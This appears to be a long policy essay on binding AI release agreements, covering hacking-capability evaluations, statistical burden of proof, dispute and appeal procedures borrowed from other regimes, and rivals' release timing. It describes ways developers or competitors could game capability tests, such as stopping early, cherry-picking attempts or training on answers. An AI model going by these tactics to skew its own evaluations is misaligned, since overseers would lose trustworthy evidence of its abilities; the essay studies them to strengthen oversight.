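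Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking tests and found that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting known flaws, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. The evidence on finding new flaws was less clear. Companies using the model reported far more flaws than before, but Anthropic was also providing up to $100 million in usage credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, which is heavily audited software, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were not just hype.

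Anthropic had predicted that competitors would need six to 18 months to release a model with hacking abilities similar to those of Mythos. Within a month, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had beaten Mythos on a range of exercises, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). But Epoch AI found that some testers had used an early version of Mythos, which was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners. Some of the people who thought Anthropic was exaggerating had therefore relied on scores that were too low.

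Talk of danger can also put customers off. Fortune (2026) describes an Anthropic television advertisement that showed a burning house and rows of tombstones while a voice asked whether people could trust AI. Altman at first thought it was satire, and Fortune suggests that Anthropic's approach may be turning users against the company.

A binding release agreement would make it less profitable to exaggerate a model's danger, because a developer that convinced everyone its model was above the threshold could not put it on general sale. The developer might still profit from the reputation, or from selling access to vetted customers if the agreement allowed it, but for most companies this would not make up for losing the mass market.

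Competitors have a more direct interest in overstating a model's danger, since a finding that it is dangerous can keep a rival product off the market. Evaluators can gain attention, donations and further work from alarming results. But exaggerated abilities are easier to expose than hidden ones, because a neutral tester can try to reproduce a high score. Repeating a test that found nothing does not show whether a better test would have found something.

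Exaggeration is harder to catch when it comes from how the test was run. A competitor could give the model hints that no attacker would have, or pay for 10,000 attempts and report only the one that worked. The parties should require anyone submitting a high score to disclose what help the model had, how much the test cost and how many attempts failed. Low scores would then be the greater worry, because a low score can be worth billions of dollars to a developer and is harder for outsiders to check.

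### Rules that would make low scores more reliable

An agreement could start by requiring a minimum amount of testing. A fixed number of tokens would soon be too small, because newer models gain more from large budgets. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which testers would find by checking whether more computing still lets a model solve harder tasks. This would prevent testers from stopping while results are still improving, but results can also level off below the model's real ability because the testers' tools are poor.

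The agreement could also require a stopping rule. Before testing began, the testers would write down which tools and budgets they would use and what result would let them stop. They would then report the score at each stage. In the earlier example, a reader who saw scores of 24, 40 and 48 would realise that the score was still climbing and might pass 50 with one more week. McFadyen and colleagues similarly want evaluators to report how scores change with the amount of computing used.

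Disclosure of this kind takes very little effort, so an agreement should include it even if the parties can't agree on anything stricter. But an outside evaluator should write or approve the stopping rule. By the time formal testing starts, the developer's staff may have used the model for months, and they could choose a rule they expect the model to pass.

Companies' own policies are a poor basis for such rules. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of them against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They found that most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing important actions. The median score for analysing and evaluating risk was 17 per cent, and a company that adopted the best practice of every competitor would have reached only 39 per cent.

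Pooled fees would be easy to arrange. Each signatory could pay a fixed share into a fund several years in advance, so that no single company could punish an evaluator for a bad result. The agreement would also have to specify what access evaluators get and when. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers can now substantially influence the timing and scope of outside assessments.

Because there are so few evaluators, the parties could choose at random which models to retest, and keep each evaluator with the same developer for a year or two. But by the earlier calculation, retesting one model in five would deter early stopping only if the penalty were at least four times the value of the release, and few companies would agree to that. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) suggests linking developers' financial obligations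 to how accurately they classify their models' risks. That would help, but the obligations would have to be very large to work on their own.

It seems more practical to retest every model that scores close to the threshold. A developer that knows its model will be thoroughly retested gains little by stopping its own tests early, even if the penalty is small. If the parties retested only models that scored between 35 and 50, a developer might aim for 34, so they would also need to retest some lower-scoring models at random. The retesting team should choose its own tools and see the first team's results only after finishing, so that it does not stop looking where the first team did. Retests of open-weight models would have to finish before release.

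## Inconclusive tests, the burden of proof and appeals

Honest and thorough testing can still end without a clear answer. Suppose an agreement forbids the release of any model that can solve at least half of the hacking tasks of a certain kind. An outside evaluator tries a new model on 276 such tasks, and the model solves 127 (46 per cent). Another 276 tasks would have given a slightly different score. The standard error, which measures how much the score typically varies between sets of tasks, is 3 percentage points.

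If the developer must show with 95 per cent confidence that the model is below the threshold, it adds 1.64 standard errors to the score. The result, 46 + 1.64 × 3 = 50.9, is not below the threshold, so the developer must withhold the model. If an objector must instead show with the same confidence that the model is above the threshold, it subtracts 1.64 standard errors. The result, 46 − 1.64 × 3 = 41.1, is not above the threshold, so the developer can release the model.

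Both calculations are correct and use the same result. They differ only in where they place the burden of proof. The required level of confidence also matters. At 90 per cent, the multiplier is 1.28 and the developer would just pass, with 49.8.

### Guard bands

Laboratories have the same problem whenever they check a product against a limit. They use a decision rule, which specifies how to allow for measurement uncertainty. Some rules include a guard band, which the calibration company MHForce (2026) defines as the interval between the limit and the acceptance limit, the value a measurement has to meet. In the example, the limit is 50 per cent and the developer needs a score of about 45, so the guard band is about 5 points wide. An objector with the burden of proof would need a score of about 55, so the guard band would be above the limit.

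ISO/IEC's *Uncertainty of measurement* (2012) explains that the acceptance limit balances the risk to the consumer of accepting a bad item against the risk to the producer of rejecting a good one. The table shows this balance for two models, each tested on 276 tasks. One would solve 54 per cent of all tasks of this kind, so its developer ought to withhold it. The other would solve 46 per cent.

| Who must prove their case | Model cleared if it solves | Model at 54% released | Model at 46% withheld |
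|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | 124 tasks or fewer | 0.2% | 62% |
| Nobody | 137 tasks or fewer | 8% | 10% |
| An objector | 151 tasks or fewer | 62% | 0.2% |

The middle row is what laboratories call simple acceptance, in which they compare the result with the limit and ignore the uncertainty. TÜV Rheinland's *Decision Rule* (2022) makes this the testing company's default unless a standard or a customer requires something else. UKAS, the British accreditation body, is more cautious. Its *LAB 48 Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023) devotes an appendix to the problem with rules that ignore uncertainty.

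Simple acceptance works fairly well if the two mistakes are about equally bad. For an open-weight model, wrongly approving release is worse because nobody can recall the model, so the developer should have to prove its case. This would rarely block models well below the threshold, since one that solves 40 per cent of such tasks would still pass 96 per cent of the time. For a hosted model, the parties could reasonably use simple acceptance or even put the burden of proof on the objector.

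The burden of proof also affects who wants a precise test. With 50 tasks, an objector could show that a model was above the threshold only if it solved at least 31, so a developer that did not carry the burden would prefer a small test. A developer that did carry it would want more tasks, and about 420 would be enough to clear a model that scored 46 per cent. The parties should fix the number beforehand, because a developer that could keep adding tasks until it passed would sometimes pass by luck.

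### What the standard error leaves out

A standard error of 3 points covers only the chance variation from which tasks the evaluator used. Under-elicitation lowers every score. If better tools would have added 8 points, the model's score would be 54, and running thousands more tasks with the old tools would shrink the standard error without correcting the score. The calculation also treats the tasks as independent. If they come from 30 practice networks, breaking into one part of a network may make the other parts easier, and the real uncertainty is larger than 3 points.

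No statistic can show whether the test reflects the real danger. A model might fail most of the tasks but solve every one involving power station control systems. Another might solve 60 per cent of the tasks, but only because nobody was defending the practice networks.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) treats capability as a stand-in for risk. Other industries often limit risk directly. British nuclear regulation, for example, treats a member of the public's yearly risk of death from a plant as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. But estimates of the risks from AI are still very unreliable. The paper therefore recommends that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds.

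The gap between the two nuclear limits suggests another way to handle an inconclusive test. An agreement could include a middle verdict that lets the developer offer the model only to vetted customers until someone has better evidence. This would work for hosted models, but publishing weights has no comparable halfway step.

### What a dispute procedure has to settle

Before the first dispute, the parties to a release agreement need to decide:

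- who may object to a threshold determination
- what evidence they may use
- who carries the burden of proof, and how strong the proof must be
- whether the developer may release the model in the meantime
- who hears an appeal
- whether the appeal covers the facts or only the procedure
- how long each step may take

Who bears the burden of proof and whether a model can be sold while its safety is in dispute are separate choices. A developer might have to prove by a deadline that its model is safe but be free to sell it until then. Or an objector might have to prove that the model is dangerous, even though the developer can't sell it in the meantime.

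The US order of 2 June left several of these choices open. WSGR Data Advisor, published by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, notes that the order gives officials no deadline for responding to developers and has them share test results only "as appropriate", which would make a determination hard to challenge.

Procedures in other fields show how some of these choices work out.

| Procedure | Who can start it | What the decider examines | Time limit | Position in the meantime |
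|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contesting an EU "systemic risk" classification | The developer | Whether the model is an exception | Two weeks to notify; none for the answer | The law presumes a systemic risk |
| Halting a chemical weapons inspection | The treaty's Executive Council | Whether the request is abusive or clearly out of scope | 12 hours | Preparations continue |
| Olympic arbitration | Any person or organisation in a dispute about the Games | The facts and the law afresh | 24 hours, which the president can extend | The decision stands unless arbitrators suspend it |
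| US drug appeals | The company seeking approval | The evidence behind the original decision | A goal of 30 days at each level | The decision stands |
| Expert determination | Either party to a contract | The technical question | 14 days to answer; none for the finding | Depends on the contract |

### Giving the developer the burden

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model's specific characteristics make it an exception. If it can't demonstrate that the model poses no systemic risk, the Commission rejects the argument and the classification applies.

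The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but it needs objective and detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission refuses, the developer must wait another six months before asking again.

A release agreement could treat test scores similarly. A score above the threshold would count against the model unless the developer could show why it was misleading in this case, for instance because the model's training data included the answers. The developer has the training records, so it makes sense to ask the developer for this proof. Complaints that apply to every model would have to wait until the parties next revised the test. Otherwise, every developer with a score just above the threshold would reopen the argument about where to set it.

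The AI Act's six-month wait before a developer can ask for a second look is tolerable because the developer may still sell a model with a systemic risk as long as it meets extra duties. A developer that had to withhold its model would lose far more during that wait. At Anthropic's recent pace of release, the model might be obsolete by the end of it.

### Letting a retest start at once

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can demand an inspection of any site in another member state. The treaty organisation's director-general gives the accused state at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only within 12 hours of receiving the request, and only if three quarters of all its members consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused can take part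 in the decision, and the council's discussions may not delay the inspectors. If the council later finds that the accuser abused the procedure, it considers whether to charge the accuser for the inspection.

The council has 41 members, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. A release agreement could make retests similarly hard to block. Otherwise, a developer might argue for weeks about whether a retest was necessary while its model remained on sale.

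However, the signatories could not simply copy the voting rule. If an agreement had six members and two were in dispute, only four could vote, but three quarters of all six would be five votes, so the members could never stop an abusive request. The agreement should count only members without a stake in the dispute, or leave the decision to evaluators and government institutes.

The automatic start is also easier to justify for a retest than for withholding a model. An unnecessary inspection wastes some time and money, and the accused state can protect secrets unrelated to the treaty. An automatic ban on sales would let a company block sales of a rival's product just by filing an objection.

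Even rules this strict may go unused. OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reports that no state has requested a challenge inspection since the treaty came into force in 1997. States have asked for improvised missions instead, for example in Syria and Ukraine. The threat of inspection may have deterred some cheating, but governments may also be reluctant to make a formal accusation that could turn out to be wrong. The procedure also might not run smoothly, because 51 states still had not designated the places where inspectors would enter by the end of May 2025. Routine retests under an AI agreement would keep its procedure in working order and make requesting a retest seem less hostile.

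### Deciding within a day

Disputes at the Olympics need quick decisions because an athlete who wins a case after the event can no longer compete in it. For each Games, the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS) sets up a temporary office with arbitrators who must be available at any time. Its *Arbitration Rules applicable to the CAS ad hoc division* require a panel, normally of three arbitrators, to decide within 24 hours of receiving an application. The panel decides by majority, or its president decides if there is no majority, and it can announce the result before giving its reasons.

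The panel can establish the facts itself, appoint an expert and order people to produce documents. If part of a dispute needs more time, the panel can decide the rest and send that part to the court's ordinary procedure, with temporary measures in place until it is decided. Athletes and sports bodies must normally try their federation's own appeals first, unless that would take too long. According to Chambers, some decisions take several days, so the deadline is not absolute.

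In an extreme emergency, the panel or the division's president can suspend a decision before hearing the other side. They consider whether the applicant would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, whether the applicant is likely to win, and whether the applicant's interests outweigh everyone else's. This would be a good test for an interim rule on AI models. Under it, even a moderately convincing objection would delay the publication of weights, but an objector would need a stronger case to suspend a hosted model.

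An AI panel could decide such interim questions in a day, but testing a model usually takes much longer. The Olympic arbitrators must all have legal training, whereas an AI panel would also need members who understand the tests. Unlike athletes, who don't set the date of their race, a developer can choose its release date and then complain that there is no time for a retest. An agreement should therefore count deadlines from the day the developer submits the model, whatever release date it has announced.

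### Appealing to the same agency

When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refuses to approve a drug, the company can appeal to more senior officials in the same agency. Under the FDA's *Formal Dispute Resolution* (2017), the company must first ask the office that made the decision to reconsider. The appeal then goes to an official at the next level of management, who aims to respond within 30 days. The official may respond by asking for clarification or a meeting, in which case a new 30-day period begins after the official receives the information or holds the meeting. Officials can consult a committee of outside experts but don't have to follow its advice.

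The company can't introduce new evidence on appeal, or even a new analysis of old data, because the original official might have decided differently after seeing it. It has to take such material back to the office that made the decision. Outsiders can rarely appeal, partly because the FDA thinks they would lack the necessary information.

*Formal Dispute Resolution and the Food and Drug Administration* (Golden, 2020) describes appeals at the FDA's drug centre from 2003 to 2014. Officials denied 84 per cent of them. The median response time was 30 days for appeals to one level of management, 211 for two and 256 for three. Officials completely overturned the earlier decision in only one of 29 appeals that went beyond the first level.

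Such a low success rate could mean that the original decisions were good or that managers tend to support their staff. Golden also quotes industry practitioners who say that a denial often includes a partial victory, such as an easier path to approval. Either way, an appeal to the tester's boss would not reassure a developer that distrusted the tester.

An AI agreement should probably allow one level of appeal, to people outside the organisation that made the decision. Even two levels at the FDA's pace would take about four times as long as the average gap between Anthropic's releases. Objectors would also need a right to appeal when a tester clears a model, since the developer has no reason to appeal.

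The ban on new evidence is harder to copy. It would stop developers from saving their best arguments for the appeal, but the best reason to doubt a low score is often a new method that draws out more of the model's ability. To avoid doing technical work itself, the appeal panel should send such a method to a tester and postpone any irreversible step until the tester has tried it.

### How final a tester's finding should be

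Many commercial contracts leave a technical question, such as the quality of a cargo, to an expert. Under the World Intellectual Property Organization's rules for this process (WIPO, 2021), a party has 14 days to answer the other's request for an expert's decision. If the parties can't agree on an expert, WIPO appoints one, and a party that doubts the expert's impartiality has seven days to object. The expert can inspect any product or process and draw conclusions from a party's refusal to cooperate.

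The finding binds the parties unless they have agreed otherwise. They have 30 days to request corrections, but only of clerical, typographical or computational errors. They can hold the expert liable only for deliberate wrongdoing.

English courts are also reluctant to reopen these findings. The judges in *Toepfer v Continental Grain Co* (1974) said that the business purpose of a quality certificate is to avoid disputes, which it would fail to do if a party could easily challenge a valid one. Under *Jones v Sherwood Services plc* (1992), a finding does not bind the parties if the expert materially departed from the instructions, for instance by valuing shares in the wrong company. CMS Law-Now's *Shell UK Ltd and Others v Enterprise Oil plc* (1999) describes a challenge on this ground, in which an expert dividing up an oil field had mapped the seabed with different software from the package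 the contract required.

Courts have strictly enforced the duty to follow instructions. Steamship Mutual's *Cargo Quality* (2002) recounts a dispute over gasoil. The contract limited its density to 0.876 kilograms per litre, measured by a named method. The inspector used a newer, more accurate method and got 0.875. Both sides agreed that the gasoil would also have passed by the named method. The Court of Appeal still ruled that the finding was not binding, because the inspector had not used the method the parties had agreed on. It would have excused only a departure so trivial that it could not make any difference to either party.

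If a release agreement prescribed exact prompts, tools and token budgets, a developer might be able to overturn a finding because the tester used better ones. The parties could instead make the named method a minimum and instruct the tester to try anything stronger that a specified attacker would have the resources to use. Developers would then know less about the test they faced, but the tester could adopt new techniques without invalidating the result.

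Cargo contracts can make findings nearly final because the buyer and seller bear most of the loss from a mistake. But if a tester wrongly clears an AI model, people who never signed the agreement could be hurt. A finding that a hosted model is safe should therefore be open to revision if new evidence of danger emerges. A finding that a model is too dangerous can be more final, as long as the developer can change the model and submit it again.

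### One dispute from start to finish

Suppose six developers have signed a release agreement. The threshold is again solving half of a secret set of hacking tasks with the model's safeguards off. Outside evaluators and government institutes determine whether a model is above or below it, and a standing panel hears appeals. A developer must show with 95 per cent confidence that its model is below the threshold before publishing the weights. An objector who wants to block a hosted model must show with the same confidence that it is above the threshold.

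A developer called Alder wants to sell a new model as a hosted service and then publish its weights. The evaluator tests the model on 420 tasks, and it solves 189, or 45 per cent. The upper bound on its success rate is 49 per cent, so the evaluator clears both forms of release on day 1. Alder starts selling the service immediately but must withhold the weights for seven days in case anyone objects.

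On day 5, a competitor called Birch submits a request with a method that lets the model keep notes and check its own work, and discloses the method's costs and failed attempts. The evaluators and institutes have 12 hours to reject the request as abusive, but they don't. A different tester tries the method on 60 of the tasks, and the model solves 36. Because there are so few tasks, the lower bound on the model's success rate is 49.6 per cent, which is too low to block the hosted service but easily enough to justify a full retest.

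Alder asks the appeal panel for permission to publish the weights on day 8 anyway. The panel refuses within 24 hours, because nobody could undo the publication and Birch might be right. The hosted service stays on sale.

By day 19 the tester has used Birch's method on all 420 tasks. The model solves 231, or 55 per cent, and the lower bound is 51 per cent. This is enough to block the hosted service, so Alder suspends it.

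Alder appeals on day 21. It argues that the tester broke its instructions by letting the model keep notes. The panel disagrees, because the agreement requires testers to use any method that an attacker with $50,000 could afford. Alder also complains that the scores exaggerate the danger because the practice networks have no defenders. That criticism applies to every model, so the panel passes it to the people who revise the tests.

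Alder's last argument is that its model's training data contained published solutions to 20 of the tasks. The tasks were secret until the retest was over, so Alder could not have known this earlier. The panel therefore accepts the new evidence and asks the tester to check it. The tester confirms that the training data contained solutions to all 20 tasks and that the model had solved every one of them.

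Without those tasks, the model's score is 211 out of 400, or 52.8 per cent, plus or minus 4.1 points. Birch can no longer show that the model is above the threshold, and Alder can't show that it is below. On day 28 the panel lets Alder resume the hosted service but forbids it to publish the weights. Either company can ask for a larger test, though if the score stayed the same, it would take about 900 tasks to show that the model is above the threshold.

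## What a rival's imminent release changes

Alder's dispute took 28 days, long enough for another company to release a similar model. Alder could then argue that withholding its own was pointless, because attackers would soon get the same help elsewhere. Real companies make this argument too, and some have written versions of it into their safety policies.

### Four premises

The argument has four premises:

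1. The rival's model has the same dangerous ability, and attackers could use it just as easily.
2. The rival will release it soon, so withholding would protect people only briefly.
3. Once one such model is available, a second adds little harm.
4. No agreement or law will make the rival wait.

If all four are true, withholding costs the developer sales and protects almost nobody.

Leading American developers often have similar models. According to Lotz, Amodei wrote in November that they are rarely more than a few months apart. But two models of similar overall strength can differ a lot in one dangerous ability, and the risk also depends on their safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model, but Anthropic put only one on general sale. A developer usually can't test a rival's unreleased model, so it has to guess at the model's abilities and safeguards.

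The developer also has to guess when its rival will release. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming model, Astra, might reach its "Critical" threshold for hacking. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached the threshold and announced stronger safeguards for the release. A competitor that had rushed out a dangerous model in August because Astra was coming anyway would have been reacting to a launch that OpenAI was slowing down.

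Even if the developer is right about the rival's release date, a few weeks' delay can be valuable. Under Project Glasswing, vetted organisations could repair their software before most attackers had a comparable model. A month helps much less against a pathogen, because nobody can develop and distribute a vaccine that quickly. Releasing a model can also bring the rival's launch forward, because the rival comes under commercial pressure and can train on the released model's answers.

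A second dangerous model usually adds some harm. Attackers banned from one service can move to the other, and a jailbreak that fails on one model may work on the other. The added harm can also accumulate. Suppose five developers each release a model 10 per cent more dangerous than the one before. Each can truthfully say that it added little, but the fifth model is 61 per cent more dangerous than the model that preceded all five.

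Rivals sometimes wait without an agreement, so a developer can be wrong to assume that its main competitor will never hold back. In November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). Either company could change its mind, and Amodei calls Anthropic's steps experiments rather than permanent commitments (Parekh, *AI*, 2026).

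A developer that believes all four premises can still let its rival release first. It could start selling a finished hosted model within days of the rival's launch, so waiting would lose it little besides the advantage of being first. If the rival instead delayed or added safeguards, the developer would not have caused the harm by acting on a wrong forecast.

### What company policies allow

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI writes that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level, presumably meaning more protective than the rival's.

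Fortune reported that critics objected to this clause when OpenAI published it. But the clause is narrower than the argument above, because it applies only after a competitor has released its model. Its weakness is that OpenAI itself judges whether the conditions are met. The clause may also change, since OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

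Anthropic makes three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two apply only to models that cross its threshold for automating AI research:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. This lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
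- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

None of these commitments requires Anthropic to wait when a careless competitor is about to release a similar model. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but admits it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. The two commitments to delay would not cover a model whose only danger was biological.

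Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework had a more general condition. The company wrote that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its stricter promise to pause AI development. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a matter of trust. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, people disagreed about whether the old promise to delay had ever applied when competitors did not delay.

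Kaplan may be right about a company acting alone. But if every company makes its caution depend on the others, no company has a reason to expect caution from the rest. A release agreement could keep an escape clause but let the evaluators, rather than the developer, decide whether a competitor's release has triggered it.

### When waiting pays

Suppose a finished model has a 0.2 probability of being above the threshold, in which case releasing it would cause harm of 100. A 30-day retest costs 5, mostly in lost sales, and catches 80 per cent of dangerous models. Releasing now causes expected harm of 0.2 × 100 = 20. Retesting first avoids 80 per cent of that harm, or 16, which is well worth the cost of 5.

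Now add a rival. Let r be the chance that, if the developer's model is dangerous, a rival causes the same harm during the wait anyway. Waiting pays if

16 × (1 − r) > 5

which means that r must be below 11/16, or about 69 per cent.

A rival's plans will often fall short of that. Suppose the rival is 90 per cent likely to release within the 30 days. If the developer's model is dangerous, there is an 80 per cent chance that the rival's is too, and a 90 per cent chance that the rival's safeguards fail to prevent the harm. Then r is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 65 per cent, and waiting is still the better choice by a small margin.

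The result depends heavily on the other numbers, so the table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Waiting pays if r is below |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| The retest wrongly flags 10% of safe models, at a cost of 20 each | 59% |
| The model is dangerous with probability 0.1 | 38% |
| The wait lasts ten days and costs a third as much | 90% |
| The rival's release would cause only half the harm | Any value |

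The calculation still leaves out the sales and benefits lost by withholding a model that really is dangerous. It also leaves out what happens after day 30. If the retest confirms the danger, the developer has to keep withholding the model, and a rival that releases in the third month still causes harm, though later.

The cost of 5 is also a guess. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent when it announced the delay. One day's trading is weak evidence of what a delay costs, but investors evidently did not panic.

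A more serious problem is that the developer bears the losses from waiting, while other people suffer most of the harm from a release. If lawsuits and lost customers made the developer bear a tenth of that harm, waiting would save it only 1.6, which is too little to make up for the delay. It would then release the model even without a rival, so its argument about competitors would be an excuse.

### If the rival has to wait too

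Suppose the rival's model is dangerous whenever the developer's is, and either alone would then cause the full harm of 100. Each company can release now or retest first. The table assumes that the two retests make independent mistakes.

| | Rival retests first | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Developer retests first | Expected harm 7.2; each pays 5 | Expected harm 20; developer pays 5 |
| Developer releases now | Expected harm 20; rival pays 5 | Expected harm 20; neither pays |

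A developer that waits alone loses 5 and prevents no harm. If both wait, there is a 64 per cent chance that both retests catch the danger, which reduces expected harm by 12.8. A developer that cares about the whole harm would therefore want to wait if it trusted its rival to do the same, and a binding agreement could provide that trust.

If a developer cares only about its own losses and bears less than 39 per cent of the harm, it loses more by waiting than it saves, even when its rival also waits. The agreement therefore needs penalties as well as trust.

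Using the same test for both models reduces expected harm in this case. One missed model is enough to cause the harm, so if the two retests always caught or missed the same dangers, expected harm would fall to 4. However, a weak shared test would miss the dangers in both models.

### Review periods and release intervals

The draft of the June 2026 order would have asked developers for access to their models up to 90 days before release. Trump called off a signing ceremony in May, reportedly after technology executives objected, and the order he signed on 2 June shortened the period to 30 days, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026).

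As Nolan explains, Amodei's proposed law would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, during which its staff can still use the model for safety and security work.

The table compares these periods with the average gap between Anthropic's recent releases, 51 days.

| Period | Length | Share of a 51-day interval |
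|---|---|---|
| Government access in the draft order | Up to 90 days | 176% |
| Government access in the signed order | Up to 30 days | 59% |
| Amodei's proposed wait | 60 to 90 days | 118% to 176% |
| Anthropic's trial of that wait | 14 days | 27% |
| METR's study of research at Anthropic | 11 weeks | 151% |

*What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* roughly estimates that frontier releases are usually four to six weeks apart. Competitors' releases can be closer together than that. OpenAI gave its partners GPT-5.6 only 17 days after Fable 5 went on sale.

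A fixed wait before public release sets a developer back less in a race than these figures suggest. If every model goes on sale 30 days late, the developer can keep building the next one in the meantime, so the delay does not grow. Amodei's wait is meant to slow development itself, so it could delay each generation of models, and those delays could add up. A company whose rivals have not agreed to the same wait could therefore fall much further behind than it would under a fixed one.

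David Sacks objects that an approval agency would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences. In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he predicts long queues of models awaiting approval. He is right that queues could form. If one team spent 90 days testing each model and a new one arrived every 51 days, the second model would wait 39 days for its test to begin and the fourth 117 days.

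With enough testers, models would not have to queue for review. If six companies released models at Anthropic's pace, evenly spaced, four teams could give each model a 30-day review, and 11 teams could give each a 90-day review. The review itself would still take time, so a developer might lose a short lead over a competitor outside the agreement.

### How each side can exploit a clock

A developer could exploit a deadline by submitting its model just before an advertised launch. If the agreement treated silence as approval, the developer could submit several models at once and hope the testers ran out of time. It could also submit an early, weaker version to start the review period, then keep improving the model while the testers worked.

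The testing period should start only when the testers have the final model and the documents they need, and it should pause whenever the developer is late in answering the testers' questions.

If any objection suspended a release for a fixed period, companies could object to delay a competitor. Suppose Birch is 21 days behind Alder and the suspension lasts 30 days. Birch could object on Alder's launch day and then release its own model nine days before Alder could. Requiring some evidence would stop the weakest objections, but Birch might have a reasonable objection and still file it mainly for the delay.

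### Making the wait shorter and fairer

If embedded evaluators started before training ended, the final model might need only ten days of testing. In the earlier example, this would raise the highest acceptable value of r from 69 to 90 per cent, and the rival would also have less time to release. The final tests would still be necessary because the last stages of training can add abilities or weaken safeguards.

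An order suspending a release during a dispute (a stay) could expire after 14 days unless a panel renewed it, so an objector would have to produce evidence quickly. This works for hosted models, because the developer can withdraw them later. It is too risky for open weights, because a developer could publish them as soon as the stay expired, even if the testers were close to a finding.

Staged access makes waiting less harmful. The developer could sell a hosted model to vetted customers during the retest, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 and OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. Defenders would get it before most attackers, and the developer would earn some revenue. But the vetted group has to stay small enough to monitor, or staged access becomes, in effect, a general release.

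If comparable models had to wait equally long, companies would have much less reason to object for tactical advantage. If Birch's objection led to a retest of Alder's model, Birch's own model would have to pass the same retest before release, so Birch could not use the delay to get ahead. Evaluators would have to decide which models were comparable, since Birch would say its model was different. A company with a safe model might also have to wait because of a dispute it did not start.

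*What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* proposes a simpler rule, a minimum gap between each developer's frontier releases. The gap might start at two weeks and grow by two weeks after each release, up to 12 or 24 weeks. Participating developers could shorten it if a developer outside the agreement refused to slow down. Launch dates are public, so anyone could check compliance. But an eight-week minimum would halve the releases of a company that launches every four weeks and wouldn't affect one that launches every 12 weeks. The rule would also delay harmless models for as long as dangerous ones.

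Rules that make competitors wait together raise the antitrust problem again. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are legally challenging and would need government support.

### The no-undercut rule

Governments that coordinate export controls have a similar problem, because one country's refusal to sell dangerous equipment achieves little if another country sells it instead. The Australia Group, whose members control exports that could help make chemical and biological weapons, addresses this with a "no-undercut" rule. Members agree that if one of them refuses an export, the others will consult it before approving an essentially identical one. An equipment export counts as essentially identical if the equipment has similar specifications and performance and is going to the same recipient.

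A release agreement could copy this rule. When evaluators blocked a model, they would tell the other signatories which dangerous ability they had found. A signatory with a similar model would then have to consult the evaluators before releasing it. This would stop a company from releasing a comparable model just because nobody had tested it properly yet.

The rule would be weaker than an equal wait, because a company could consult the evaluators and release anyway. Comparing two AI models would also be harder for evaluators than comparing two fermenters is for officials. But the rule is less intrusive, and competitors would receive a warning they might otherwise never hear.

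The agreement should require consultation before release. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional weapons and related technology, a member can approve a sale that another member recently refused and report it afterwards. With dangerous model weights, a report made after a company had published them would come too late.

### When an outsider publishes first

These rules do not apply to a developer that never signed. Sacks argues that approval rules would handicap the United States because China would not adopt them. Amodei rejects a general pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

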